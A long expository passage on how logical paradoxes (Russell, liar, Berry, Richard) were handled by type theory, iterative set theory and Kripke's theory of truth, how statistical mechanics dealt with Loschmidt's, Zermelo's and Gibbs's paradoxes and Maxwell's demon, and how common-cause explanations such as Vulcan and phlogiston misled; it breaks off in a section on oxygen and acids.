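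Levels of classes do not resolve the liar, so the theory also ranks propositions by *order*. A proposition about all propositions of order n has order n + 1. Someone who says "I am lying" must then mean "I am asserting a false proposition of order n", for some n. This proposition has order n + 1, so it is not about itself. Whitehead and Russell also considered a speaker who means all of these versions at once. The version about first-order propositions is false, because the speaker is not asserting any. But that version is a second-order proposition, so the speaker is asserting a false second-order proposition, and the next version is true. The versions continue to alternate between false and true without a contradiction. Berry's phrase similarly becomes a name of higher order than the names it is about.

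This would be an excellent example of a common root, except that the theory of types also ruled out definitions that ordinary mathematics needs. Suppose a mathematician defines a number as the smallest real number that is at least as large as everything in some set. The definition refers to all real numbers, including the one it defines, and the study of continuous quantities depends on definitions like this. To make up for their loss, Whitehead and Russell added an axiom of reducibility, which states that for any property, of whatever order, there is a property of the lowest suitable order that is true of exactly the same things. They conceded that the axiom was hardly self-evident and defended it by its consequences, much as a physicist might defend a hypothesis. In 1903 Russell had considered separating propositions into types and thought it harsh and artificial. The theory of types blocked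 all seven paradoxes, but its need for the axiom suggests that it forbade too much.

### Ramsey's two groups

In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the paradoxes fall into two groups. Russell's and Burali-Forti's paradoxes involve "only logical or mathematical terms such as class and number" (quoted in Terzian 2020, *Sets, lies, and analogy*), and would arise within mathematics unless prevented. The liar and the paradoxes of Richard, Berry and Grelling also involve language or thought, through notions such as naming, defining and meaning. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano had made a similar distinction in 1906, when he remarked that Richard's paradox belongs to linguistics and not to mathematics.

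The theory of types gave Ramsey good evidence for separating the two groups of paradoxes. Its levels of classes deal with the paradoxes of set theory, its orders of propositions deal with the liar and similar paradoxes, and each part works without the other. Mathematics needs only the levels, so mathematicians could drop the orders and the awkward axiom of reducibility that came with them. Russell had also banned definitions that refer to a group containing the thing defined, but Ramsey denied that all of them are faulty. For example, identifying a man as the tallest in a group he belongs to involves no vicious circle.

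Ramsey recognised that assigning the second group of paradoxes to linguistics does not solve them, because linguists could just as easily blame mathematics. *Intensionality and Paradoxes in Ramsey's 'The Foundations of Mathematics'* (2010) argues that "logical" and "semantic" are the wrong labels for his two groups, and Graham Priest thinks that separating them was a mistake. Still, the two groups had different histories after Ramsey divided them.

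### From contradiction to theorem

Ernst Zermelo had already dealt with the first group in 1908 by a different method. He wanted axioms narrow enough to exclude the contradictions and broad enough to keep everything valuable in set theory. His most important change was to replace naive comprehension with the axiom of *separation*. Under this axiom, for any set M and any definite condition, the members of M that meet the condition form a set. Diagonal Argument's *Set Theory Jottings 11. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 2)* (2025) quotes Zermelo's statement that sets "must always be separated as subsets from sets already given".

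Russell's argument now proves that there is no set of all sets, rather than producing a contradiction. Let M be any set, and let M₀ be the set of the members of M that are not members of themselves. If M₀ were a member of M, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, which is impossible. So M₀ is not a member of M, and therefore no set contains every set.

For example, let M have two members, the empty set and the set whose only member is the empty set. Neither contains itself, so M₀ equals M, and M is not one of its own members.

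Cantor's paradox disappears without a universal set, and his proof still shows that every set has a larger one. Nobody can state Burali-Forti's paradox in Zermelo's system, which has no general notion of an ordinal. Later versions of set theory do have one, and in those versions his argument proves that the ordinals don't form a set, as Cantor had said.

Zermelo could not prove his axioms consistent and claimed only that they removed the known contradictions. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, which makes such a proof hard to get. Mathematicians instead trust the axioms because a century of use has produced no contradiction.

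Zermelo believed that separation also excluded Richard's paradox, because a condition had to be "definite". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he explained this word only informally. Later logicians made it precise by allowing only conditions written in a formal language about membership. "Definable in English" is not such a condition, so Richard's paradox cannot arise in set theory, but this restriction does not resolve the puzzle about English.

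Zermelo's 1908 axioms blocked the set-theoretic paradoxes but did not explain why a clear condition like "is not a member of itself" fails to determine a set.

### Sets in stages

The usual explanation is now the *iterative conception*. *The iterative conception of set* (Boolos, 1971) describes forming sets in stages. At each stage, one forms every collection of the things available from earlier stages. If one starts with nothing, the first stage gives only the empty set. The second adds the set whose one member is the empty set, which makes two sets in all. There are 4 sets after the third stage, 16 after the fourth, and 65,536 after the fifth. Another stage follows all the finite ones and collects what they produced, and the process continues without end.

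On this picture, the members of a set always come before the set, so no set can be a member of itself. Russell's R would then contain every set, so it could form only after every set had formed. There is no such stage, because every stage has another after it. The same reasoning rules out Cantor's universal set, and also a set of all ordinals, since new ordinals keep appearing at later stages. The picture also justifies Separation. When a set forms, all its members are already available, so any selection of them can form a set too.

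Boolos accepts that naive comprehension is natural and that the argument for it has great force. Any predicate divides things into those it applies to and those it doesn't, and it seems perverse to deny that the things it applies to form a collection. But this argument treats a set as whatever satisfies a description, whereas in the iterative conception a set is built from its members. People may slide between these two ideas without noticing, which would explain why R looked unavoidable. Boolos also thinks that logicians might have arrived at the iterative conception even if naive set theory had been consistent, because it is so odd to suppose that a collection is one of its own members. He contrasts the iterative conception with rival theories, such as those of W. V. Quine, that avoid the paradoxes through technical restrictions with no other motive.

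*Iterative Conceptions of Set*, a recent introduction, reports that many people think this idea solves the paradoxes. If they are right, the paradoxes all arise from the assumption that the instances of any condition, however far they extend, form a single completed object.

### Did the explanation come too late?

One objection is that people devised this explanation after settling on the axioms. The history partly supports this. Hazen (2005), in *Iterative Set Theory*, recalls that Gödel presented set theory this way in a 1933 lecture that stayed unpublished for decades, and that few philosophers knew of the idea before Boolos's article. But the idea may be older than the axioms. Some historians find it in Cantor's work. In 1906 the mathematician Arthur Schönflies argued that forming a new set leaves the sets used to form it unchanged, so that no set can contain itself and there is no universal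 set.

A late explanation can still be correct, but it may have been fitted to the answer people wanted. The iterative conception does not fit the axioms perfectly. Modern set theory adds to Zermelo's axioms one called *replacement*, under which swapping each member of a set for some other object always yields a set. Boolos doubted that the iterative conception justifies this axiom and later supported it with a different idea, that a collection is a set if it is not too large. This counts against the suspicion that somebody designed the conception to deliver the axioms, but it also means the conception doesn't explain all of them.

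The more serious difficulty is explaining what "earlier" means. Boolos warns that sets are not really being created all the time, so the stages are a metaphor, and the explanation needs a literal sense in which some sets come before others. *Against the iterative conception of set* argues that no available account of this order works. For instance, if people literally construct sets, it is hard to see how they construct the empty set out of nothing.

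Terzian defends the standard axioms in another way. She grants that the paradoxes influenced them, but argues that the paradoxes also influenced almost every rival, and that mathematicians have found the standard axioms more successful than any other theory of sets. That is a good reason to use the axioms, but whether they dissolve the paradoxes or only block them still depends on the iterative conception.

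Russell's and Cantor's paradoxes deserve the grade *dissolved*, though nobody has explained priority to everyone's satisfaction. Burali-Forti's is closer to *recast*. The ordinals are well-ordered, and the answer that they are not a set leaves people wondering why this ordering has no length when every shorter one does. *Axiom of limitation of size* quotes Zermelo's 1930 reply that what is too large to be a set in one model of the axioms is "a perfectly good, valid set" in the next. This removes the contradiction but raises the question of whether "all sets" refers to any definite totality, which mathematicians can do their work without answering.

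### Truth in levels and in stages

No comparable idea settled the paradoxes in Ramsey's other group. Tarski started from a principle about truth as natural as naive comprehension: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The principle gives "L is true if and only if L is not true", which has the same form as the second line of Russell's paradox. Tarski showed that no language can combine ordinary logic, names for its own sentences, and this principle applied to all of them. Terzian explains that similar contradictions follow from the natural principles about naming and defining.

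Tarski's rule for blocking the liar, applied repeatedly, puts languages in levels, each richer than the last. It also blocks Berry's, Richard's and Grelling's paradoxes. "Nameable in language 1" is a phrase of language 2, so Berry's phrase belongs to language 2 and is not among the language 1 names it talks about. The result is most satisfying for Richard's paradox, which also yields a theorem that Poincaré put as "there is no definable enumeration of definable reals". The mathematician Émile Borel explained why one might expect this. It is easy to list phrases in alphabetical order, but to list the numbers they define, one must know which phrases define a number, and that can depend on unsolved mathematical problems. This dissolves Richard's paradox for a fixed formal language, but the levels only block it for English, which contains the word "definable".

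English speakers do not keep to levels, however. In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with the Watergate scandal. Suppose John Dean says that everything Richard Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each statement would have to be one level above the other. Yet if Dean has also said something true about Watergate, anyone can see that Nixon's statement is false.

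Kripke proposed that a language can contain its own word "true" if that word acquires its meaning in stages. At first "true" applies to nothing. Sentences that don't use the word have their ordinary values, so "Snow is white" is true. At the next stage the word applies to that sentence, which makes "'Snow is white' is true" true as well, and so on. A general claim becomes false as soon as it has one false instance, even if other instances have no value yet. Nixon's statement gets its value this way. After infinitely many stages the process reaches a *fixed point*, where another stage would change nothing. The word "true" then applies to exactly the sentences that are true in that language.

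The liar never gets a truth value, because it would have to have one before it could be given one. "This sentence is true" never gets one either. It isn't contradictory, but nothing seems to make it true or false. Kripke called such sentences ungrounded. This does diagnose the problem, and it resembles the iterative conception of sets, in which a set that contained itself would have to exist before it could form.

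### The liar's revenge

The resemblance ends when somebody tries to state the diagnosis. Let S be the sentence "S is either false or without a truth value", and consider the three possibilities:

- If S is true, then what it says is so, and it is false or has no value. Then it isn't true.
- If S is false, then it is false or has no value, which is just what it says. Then it is true.
- If S has no truth value, then again what it says is so, and it is true.

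Logicians call this the *revenge problem*, because the notion that solved the old paradox can be used to construct a new one. Kripke's construction stays consistent only because its language has no expression that correctly picks out every sentence without a value. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", since saying that the liar has no value requires a richer language.

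This is why the solution for sets does not carry over directly to the liar. Set theorists could answer Russell by denying that R exists, and mathematics lost little. Nobody can deny that the liar sentence exists, since anyone can write it down. One can deny that it is true, false or meaningful, but another sentence can then make the same denial about itself. Russell held that the liar fails to state a proposition, but "This sentence does not state a true proposition" is as troublesome as the original. The principle that Tarski's argument threatens is also harder to give up than naive comprehension, because Tarski thought that a word which did not obey it would not mean "true".

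Later proposals tend to move the difficulty elsewhere. Hartry Field's 2008 theory no longer requires every sentence to be either true or not true. One can then say that the liar is "not determinately true". But describing the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true" requires a stronger term, which can be used to form another such sentence, and so on, so no single term covers all the defective sentences. Čulina's 2023 proposal starts from one of Kripke's fixed points and adds a second, ordinary valuation, in which one can truthfully say that the first gave the liar no value. This handles S well if "truth value" in S refers to the first valuation. But by Tarski's theorem, the language still cannot define truth for the second valuation.

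Terzian observes that there are consistent theories of both truth and sets, but that only the theories of sets are widely considered satisfactory in other respects. The liar is therefore best graded *recast*. Kripke and his successors have turned it into the question of whether any language can fully describe which of its own sentences are true, false or neither, and they disagree about the answer.

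## Which paradoxes about heat did statistical mechanics resolve, and which needed other ideas?

In the second half of the nineteenth century, physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. This explanation grew into statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of large bodies from the probable behaviour of their many small parts. It accounted for many known facts about gases but also ran into a cluster of paradoxes and anomalies. Physicists resolved some of them by counting the possible arrangements of molecules, but others needed quantum theory or an assumption about the early universe.

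### Counting arrangements

Thermodynamics, the older theory of heat, deals with measurable quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without reference to molecules. Under its second law, a quantity called entropy never decreases in an isolated system. Entropy rises when heat flows from a hot body to a cold one, or when a gas spreads into an empty space.

In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an explanation of entropy. A complete description of a gas would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but observers know only a few overall facts, which fit a huge number of different arrangements. If W is that number, the entropy is

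S = k log W,

where k is a very small constant. The logarithm is there because the entropies of two separate bodies add, whereas their numbers of arrangements multiply. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann’s Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) points out.

In 1907 Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest invented a simple model to make the paradoxes easier to think about. Two urns contain 100 numbered balls between them. At each step, somebody draws a number from 1 to 100 at random and moves the ball with that number to the other urn. The urns represent the two halves of a box of gas, and an observer sees only how many balls each holds.

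Only one arrangement puts all the balls in the left urn, but about 10²⁹ arrangements put 50 in each. There are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements in total, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and in 96 per cent of them the left urn holds between 40 and 60 balls. If it starts with n₀ balls, the average number after t steps is

50 + (n₀ − 50) × 0.98ᵗ.

Starting from 100 balls in the left urn, the average number there is 68 after 50 steps, 57 after 100 and 51 after 200. The average falls because, while the left urn is fuller, the next number drawn is more likely to belong to a ball in it. Nothing pushes the balls towards an even split. Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani (2019) proved in *Irreversibility and typicality* that, with very many balls, almost every individual run stays close to the average.

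Counting arrangements also requires deciding which ones to treat as equally likely. Boltzmann first divided a molecule's possible states into equal steps of energy and got the wrong distribution of velocities. Equal steps of position and momentum gave the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that getting the right answer does not justify the choice.

### Loschmidt reverses the molecules

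In 1872 Boltzmann had made the stronger claim that collisions between molecules could never increase a quantity he defined, H, whatever state the gas started in. H behaves like entropy with a minus sign.

Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's friend and former teacher, saw a problem in 1876. Suppose one molecule is moving and all the others lie still at the bottom of a container. Collisions gradually share out the energy until the gas reaches equilibrium. If every velocity were then reversed at once, the gas would have to retrace its history until one molecule again had all the energy, because the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time. H would rise on the way back, which Boltzmann's theorem had ruled out.

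Boltzmann replied that such starting states are improbable enough to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this answer far from satisfactory, because reversing the velocities should not change how probable a state is. Anyone who ignores the reversed state must therefore also ignore the original. The theorem then applies only to a gas already in equilibrium, where H no longer decreases.

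In 1894, S. H. Burbury and G. H. Bryan traced the problem to Boltzmann's assumption that the velocities of molecules are independent just before they collide, an assumption now called *molecular chaos*. Boltzmann had thought it almost self-evident. But a collision creates a relation between the velocities of the two molecules. When the gas runs backwards, molecules that have just collided become molecules that are about to collide, so their velocities are not independent beforehand and the assumption fails. Boltzmann's theorem distinguished past from future because, without realizing it, he had assumed independence only before collisions and not after.

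In 1895 Boltzmann stated his theorem as a claim about probability, which the urns illustrate. Once a long run has settled down, any sequence of steps is as probable as the same sequence in reverse. At a random moment when the left urn holds 90 balls, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will hold 89 after the next step, and the same chance that it held 89 before the last one. So in 81 per cent of cases the 90 is a peak, in 18 per cent it is on a slope, and in 1 per cent it is the bottom of a dip. Boltzmann similarly claimed that if H is high for a gas, it will probably be lower soon and was probably lower a moment ago.

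Loschmidt's objection therefore counts as *dissolved*. The contradiction came from treating a statistical assumption as part of mechanics, and the assumption was plausible enough that able physicists overlooked it for two decades.

Still, no one has fully derived the behaviour of gases. Boltzmann never proved his statistical claims. A century later Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation holds for most starting states of a thin gas, but only for about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) reports that later proofs cover longer times in some cases, such as a gas expanding into a vacuum. The chemist Ilya Prigogine and his school rejected the whole approach, arguing that large bodies cannot behave irreversibly if their molecules behave reversibly. The urns are a good reply,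 since their individual moves are as reversible as a random process can be.

### Zermelo waits for them to return

The next objection came in 1896 from Ernst Zermelo, then an assistant to Max Planck. Poincaré had proved that an isolated mechanical system in a closed container will, from almost any starting state, eventually come back as close to that state as one likes. Zermelo argued that a gas that has spread out from the left half of a box must therefore some day gather there again, and its entropy must fall. He concluded that thermodynamics and the molecular theory of gases, as he understood it, could not both be literally true.

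Mark Kac calculated the waiting time for the urns in 1947. If all N balls start in the left urn, the mean time until they are all there again is 2ᴺ steps. That is 8 steps for 3 balls and 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 100 balls. At a million steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 million billion years, or three million times the age of the universe.

Some waits can be short even when the average is long. One run in a hundred returns after two steps, because the same number comes up twice in a row. Kac also found that the spread of the waiting times is about as large as their mean. *Recurrence Times for the Ehrenfest Model* (Bellman and Harris, 1951) analyzes a version in which the balls move at random moments. It shows that if the balls start evenly divided, the chance that they all gather in one chosen urn within a small fraction of the mean time is roughly equal to that fraction. At a million steps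 a second, the chance of seeing this in the first 40 million years is about one in a billion.

Boltzmann estimated the recurrence time for a cubic centimetre of air at about 10^(10¹⁹) seconds, a number with ten billion billion digits. But *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) says that replying to Zermelo that nobody will live to see a recurrence misses the point. He had asked whether the second law could be strictly true of a mechanical system, and it cannot. The better answer is to accept his conclusion and treat the law as a statement about what is overwhelmingly probable. People took it for a law without exceptions because the exceptions in any visible amount of gas are far too rare to notice. Giving up the strict second law therefore *dissolves* the recurrence paradox too.

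Loschmidt's and Zermelo's paradoxes both stem from the belief that mechanics alone could guarantee that entropy never falls. But they arose only when physicists tried to derive the second law from the motion of molecules, so they are better evidence that statistical mechanics could resolve its own difficulties than that it resolved older ones. Physicists still dispute how much the answers to these paradoxes assume. Weaver, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, argues that Boltzmann's original theorem survives both objections with no statistical assumption beyond molecular chaos.

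### Why was entropy lower in the past?

The urn with 90 balls raises a further problem, because the reasoning that predicts a more even split in the future also predicts one in the past. The same problem arises for a half-melted ice cube in a warm room. Most arrangements of molecules that fit what we see will lead to a smaller ice cube in ten minutes. Since the laws of mechanics are reversible, most of them also came from a smaller ice cube ten minutes ago. This leads to the conclusion, which nobody believes, that the ice probably formed by itself out of lukewarm water.

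The usual solution is to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. We should then count only the arrangements that could have developed from such a beginning, and in nearly all of those, the ice came out of a freezer. Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000) discusses this "Past-Hypothesis" in the same chapter as the reversibility objections. Boltzmann had already written that one could explain the second law mechanically by the unprovable assumption that "the universe is in an improbable state".

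Boltzmann also considered whether our part of the universe is an enormous chance fluctuation out of equilibrium, but if it were, our records of the past would probably be misleading. In the urns, there are about 17 trillion arrangements with 90 balls on the left for every one with 100. If we know only that the left urn now holds 90, the count is therefore much more likely to have drifted up to 90 than to have come down from 100. Similarly, if the universe were a fluctuation, its present state, including those records, would be much more likely to have arisen by chance than to have developed from a past with even lower entropy.

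The philosopher John Earman argued in 2006 that the assumption about the early universe is "not even false", because nobody has given the universe's entropy at that time a clear enough meaning. Statistical mechanics explains why entropy rises from a low starting point but leaves open why it started low, so it *recasts* the puzzle of time's direction as one about the early universe.

### Mixing a gas with itself

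A different paradox, named after the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs, arises from the counting itself. A partition divides a box into halves of volume V, each containing N molecules at the same temperature and pressure. If the halves hold different gases, removing the partition lets each gas spread into twice the space, and the entropy rises. If they hold the same gas, nothing noticeable happens. Putting the partition back restores the original situation, so the entropy should not have changed.

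But suppose we count arrangements by giving every molecule a label. Each of the 2N molecules now has twice as many possible positions, so W grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ. The entropy therefore rises by

k ln 2²ᴺ = 2Nk ln 2.

For one mole of gas on each side, this comes to 11.5 joules per kelvin, which is correct if the two gases are different but wrong if they are the same.

The standard remedy is to divide the number of arrangements of N identical molecules by N!, the number of ways to distribute N labels among them. Before the partition goes, the count is then proportional to (Vᴺ/N!)². Afterwards it is proportional to (2V)²ᴺ/(2N)!. The ratio of the two is

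2²ᴺ × (N!)²/(2N)! ≈ √(πN).

If N is 10²², the entropy now rises by only 26k, compared with about 10²²k before the correction. This small increase is real, because without a partition the numbers of molecules on the two sides can fluctuate slightly. If the gases are different, the same rule still gives an increase of 2Nk ln 2, because each gas keeps its own N! before and after mixing.

Many textbooks justify dividing by N! by appealing to quantum theory, in which exchanging identical particles does not produce a new state. Classical particles follow separate paths, so swapping two of them seems to produce a new arrangement. *The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) points out that if quantum theory were the only justification, the paradox would imply that the world is quantum mechanical. That would be a surprisingly strong conclusion to draw from removing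 a partition.

There are good reasons to doubt that the step needs quantum theory. *The Logic of Identity* (2014) recalls that Gibbs defended it on the ground that the molecules are indistinguishable, and *The Gibbs Paradox and the Physical Criteria for the Indistinguishability* (Unnikrishnan, 2018) argues that indistinguishability is already a feature of classical mechanics. *The Gibbs Paradox Revisited* (2010) adds that quantum particles in a thin gas, like classical ones, occupy different places and follow separate paths, so they are just as distinguishable.

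We get the same result even if we keep the labels. Before we remove the partition, nobody knows which N of the 2N molecules are on the left, so there are (2N)!/(N!)² possibilities. If we include them, the count is V²ᴺ × (2N)!/(N!)² before and (2V)²ᴺ after, and the ratio is again about √(πN). The false entropy came from assuming that we knew which molecules were in each half at the start but not at the end, although no measurement had ever established this.

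This argument seems enough to call the Gibbs paradox *dissolved* without quantum theory. The paradox would be merely *blocked* if people divided by N! only to get the right answer. Physicists still disagree about the best explanation. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also rejects the quantum account for classical systems, but says that the classical literature lacks a concise alternative.

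### The cost of a demon's memory

James Clerk Maxwell, who helped found the molecular theory of gases, imagined a way to violate the second law at will, rather than through a chance fluctuation. A tiny demon guards a door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules pass only to the right and slow ones only to the left, so the right side heats up and the left side cools. *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the demon would do this without doing any external work on the gas.

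In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing one molecule, at the temperature T of its surroundings. The demon slides a partition into the middle and looks to see which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition like a piston until it again has the whole box. The work gained is

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

where the volume V goes from half the box to the whole box. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat. The box ends as it began, so the demon could repeat the cycle and turn as much heat into work as it wanted. Szilard concluded that finding out where the molecule is must cost at least as much entropy as the cycle saves.

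Later work attributed the unavoidable heat to erasing information rather than to measuring. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasure takes a memory that could be in either of two states and leaves it in one. The laws of mechanics never turn two different states of the world into the same one, so the difference must end up somewhere else, as heat. In 1982 his colleague Charles Bennett argued that a careful enough demon can measure with no minimum release of heat, but its memory then contains a record of which half the molecule was in. To complete the cycle, the demon has to erase that record, which uses up the kT ln 2 it gained.

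In the late 1990s, John Earman and John Norton objected to using Landauer's principle to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. If we assume that the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it cannot break that law, and we don't need any claim about information to show this. Without that assumption, Landauer's principle needs support that doesn't come from the second law, and they found no adequate proof of that kind.

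Their objection is strong against using the principle as an independent proof that demons are impossible, but Bennett's analysis is still useful as a consistent account of where the compensating entropy arises. The argument from mechanics also provides part of what they ask for, since it shows that if the gas ends up with fewer possible arrangements, the demon and its surroundings must end up with more. Getting from this to a general limit on heat and work takes further assumptions about what counts as a demon's memory and as a completed cycle. Maxwell's demon is therefore *recast* as the question of how much entropy any device that sorts molecules must produce, and whether one can prove this without assuming the second law.

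### Kelvin's two clouds

Counting arrangements did not resolve the anomaly in the specific heats of gases, meaning how much heat it takes to warm them. Statistical mechanics made a definite but incorrect prediction about them.

The prediction rests on the *equipartition theorem*. In equilibrium, each independent way in which a molecule can hold energy has the same average share, kT/2. If there are f shares, warming the gas by one degree in a closed container takes fk/2 per molecule. If the gas can expand at constant pressure, it takes an extra k for the work of expanding. The ratio of the two specific heats is therefore

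(f/2 + 1)/(f/2) = 1 + 2/f.

A single atom can move in three directions, so f = 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. Mercury vapour, argon and helium come very close to this. A molecule of two atoms can also rotate about two axes, which adds two shares, and vibrate along the line between the atoms. The vibration adds two more, one for its motion and one for the stretching of the bond. So f = 7, and the ratio should be 9/7, or about 1.29. But air, which consists almost entirely of two-atom molecules, has a measured ratio of about 1.4, which is the value for f = 5, as if the molecules never vibrated.

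Maxwell called this the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had yet met. Boltzmann suggested that the molecules might interact with the ether, the medium thought to carry light. But Maxwell feared that this would add more ways to hold energy, when the theory already predicted too many. Supposing that the bond is very stiff doesn't help either, because the theorem gives a stiff bond the same share of energy as a weak one. Lord Rayleigh wished for an "escape from the destructive simplicity of the general conclusion".

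*Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901) is an expanded version of a lecture Lord Kelvin gave in April 1900. He said that two clouds obscured the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. One was how the earth can move through the ether, and the other was the equipartition theorem, which Kelvin thought was false. His assistant William Anderson worked through more than five thousand collisions by hand, drawing cards from shuffled packs to supply random velocities. In one test with 300 collisions, one kind of atom had 2.41 times as much energy as another, although by Kelvin's reading of the theorem they should have had the same. Kelvin recommended that physicists simply "deny the conclusion".

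Rayleigh came closer to the truth when he suspected that the fault lay in general dynamics and not only in the theory of gases. The equipartition theorem follows from classical mechanics, which is wrong about molecules. In quantum theory, a vibration can take up energy only in steps of a fixed size. For nitrogen at room temperature, one step is about eleven times kT, so collisions very rarely supply enough energy to start the vibration. It therefore takes up less than a five-hundredth of the heat that equipartition predicts, which leaves f = 5 and a heat capacity ratio of 1.4.

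Statistical mechanics did not resolve this anomaly. Quantum theory changed which arrangements to count, and thinking about entropy or probability could not have revealed that change. The method of counting stayed the same, and Baldovin and colleagues describe quantum theory's effect on the foundations of statistical mechanics as mainly technical.

Kelvin's two clouds were problems with the ether and with specific heats. Many textbooks say instead that he complacently mentioned two small clouds in an otherwise clear sky, one of which was the radiation from hot bodies. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, checked thirteen such accounts and found all of them inaccurate. Kelvin did not mention that radiation or call the clouds small, and he described the one about the ether as "very dense". Passon traces the removal of the other cloud to Einstein's work on specific heats in 1907. By then Einstein's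 special theory of relativity had already dealt with the ether. So one theory had two prominent anomalies at the same time, and they turned out to have different causes. Kelvin never suggested that they had the same one. For the ether he mentioned a proposal by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies contract slightly, which would not have explained the specific heats.

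## When has a common theme misled, and what do the remembered successes hide?

In the four cases below, scientists proposed one cause, or one kind of cause, for a whole group of facts, which Kelvin did not do for his two clouds. Three of the proposals were wrong and the fourth is in serious doubt. Such failures matter for judging how often a shared theme has a common cause, but books about great discoveries tend to leave them out.

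### The planet Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, calls this a spectacular vindication of Newton and introduces William Sheehan and Tony Misch's history of what Le Verrier tried next.

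Mercury's orbit also didn't match predictions. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves round. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but it was moving 38 arcseconds more. Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, astronomers took this as very good news, because an unexplained discrepancy might lead to a discovery.

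Le Verrier again proposed an unseen mass, this time between Mercury and the Sun. He recognized that a single planet at about a sixth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly Mercury's mass to produce the effect. It would then outshine Mercury, and people should have noticed it during total eclipses, so he thought a ring of small bodies more likely. But a few months later a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and named the planet Vulcan.

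Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. During the eclipse of 1878, two American observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported strange objects near the Sun. Their corrected positions disagreed, so according to Sheehan and Misch, the two men had found either four new planets or, more likely, none. In 1908 cameras from the Lick Observatory recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, and astronomers could identify every one.

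Others tried changing the law of gravitation. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 180° × δ in each revolution. Hall's figure gives 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions Mercury makes in a century. But the Moon orbits the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so the same change would turn its orbit by nearly 140 extra arcseconds. Astronomers soon realised that the Moon's motion ruled this out.

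Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with his general theory of relativity. In this theory the perihelion advances in each revolution by an angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 a century. For Uranus it is only about 0.002 arcseconds a century, which nobody could have noticed. Relativity could not have explained why Uranus strayed, and an unseen planet did not explain Mercury. Two planets had departed from the predictions of the same theory, and the causes were unrelated.

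### Phlogiston and the metals

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. They thought a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a calx, the powder that remains when the metal is heated in air. Norton (2025), in *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*, quotes Thomas Kuhn on how much this explained. In the theory, bodies burned because they were rich in phlogiston, and metals resembled one another much more than their ores did because they all contained phlogiston.

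Phlogiston theory held that a metal contained everything in its calx plus phlogiston, so the metal should have been heavier than the calx. Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed volume of air for twelve days and collected 45 grains of red calx. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into 41½ grains of mercury and released about as much gas as the air had lost. So the metal was lighter than its calx, and the calx had formed by taking a gas from the air. Lavoisier called the gas oxygen. Some defenders of phlogiston replied that it made bodies lighter, which saved the theory but meant that phlogiston was unlike any other substance.

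The theme was partly sound. Burning, rusting and breathing do belong together, because all of them use oxygen. But the shine and conductivity of metals belong to a separate cluster, which oxygen does not explain. Chemists who gave up phlogiston therefore lost an explanation of these properties, and got a better one only in the twentieth century, when physicists traced them to electrons that move freely through the metal.

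Norton blames a false assumption about chemistry, in line with his general view that inferences of this kind are only as good as the facts behind them. Chemists assumed that compounds inherit the properties of their ingredients, so a property shared by many bodies would indicate a shared ingredient. Table salt is a counterexample, since it consists of sodium, a metal that explodes in water, and chlorine, a poisonous gas.

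### Oxygen and the acids

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept the assumption. Burning sulphur, phosphorus or carbon produces substances that form acids in water, and he concluded that oxygen makes acids acidic. "Oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-former".

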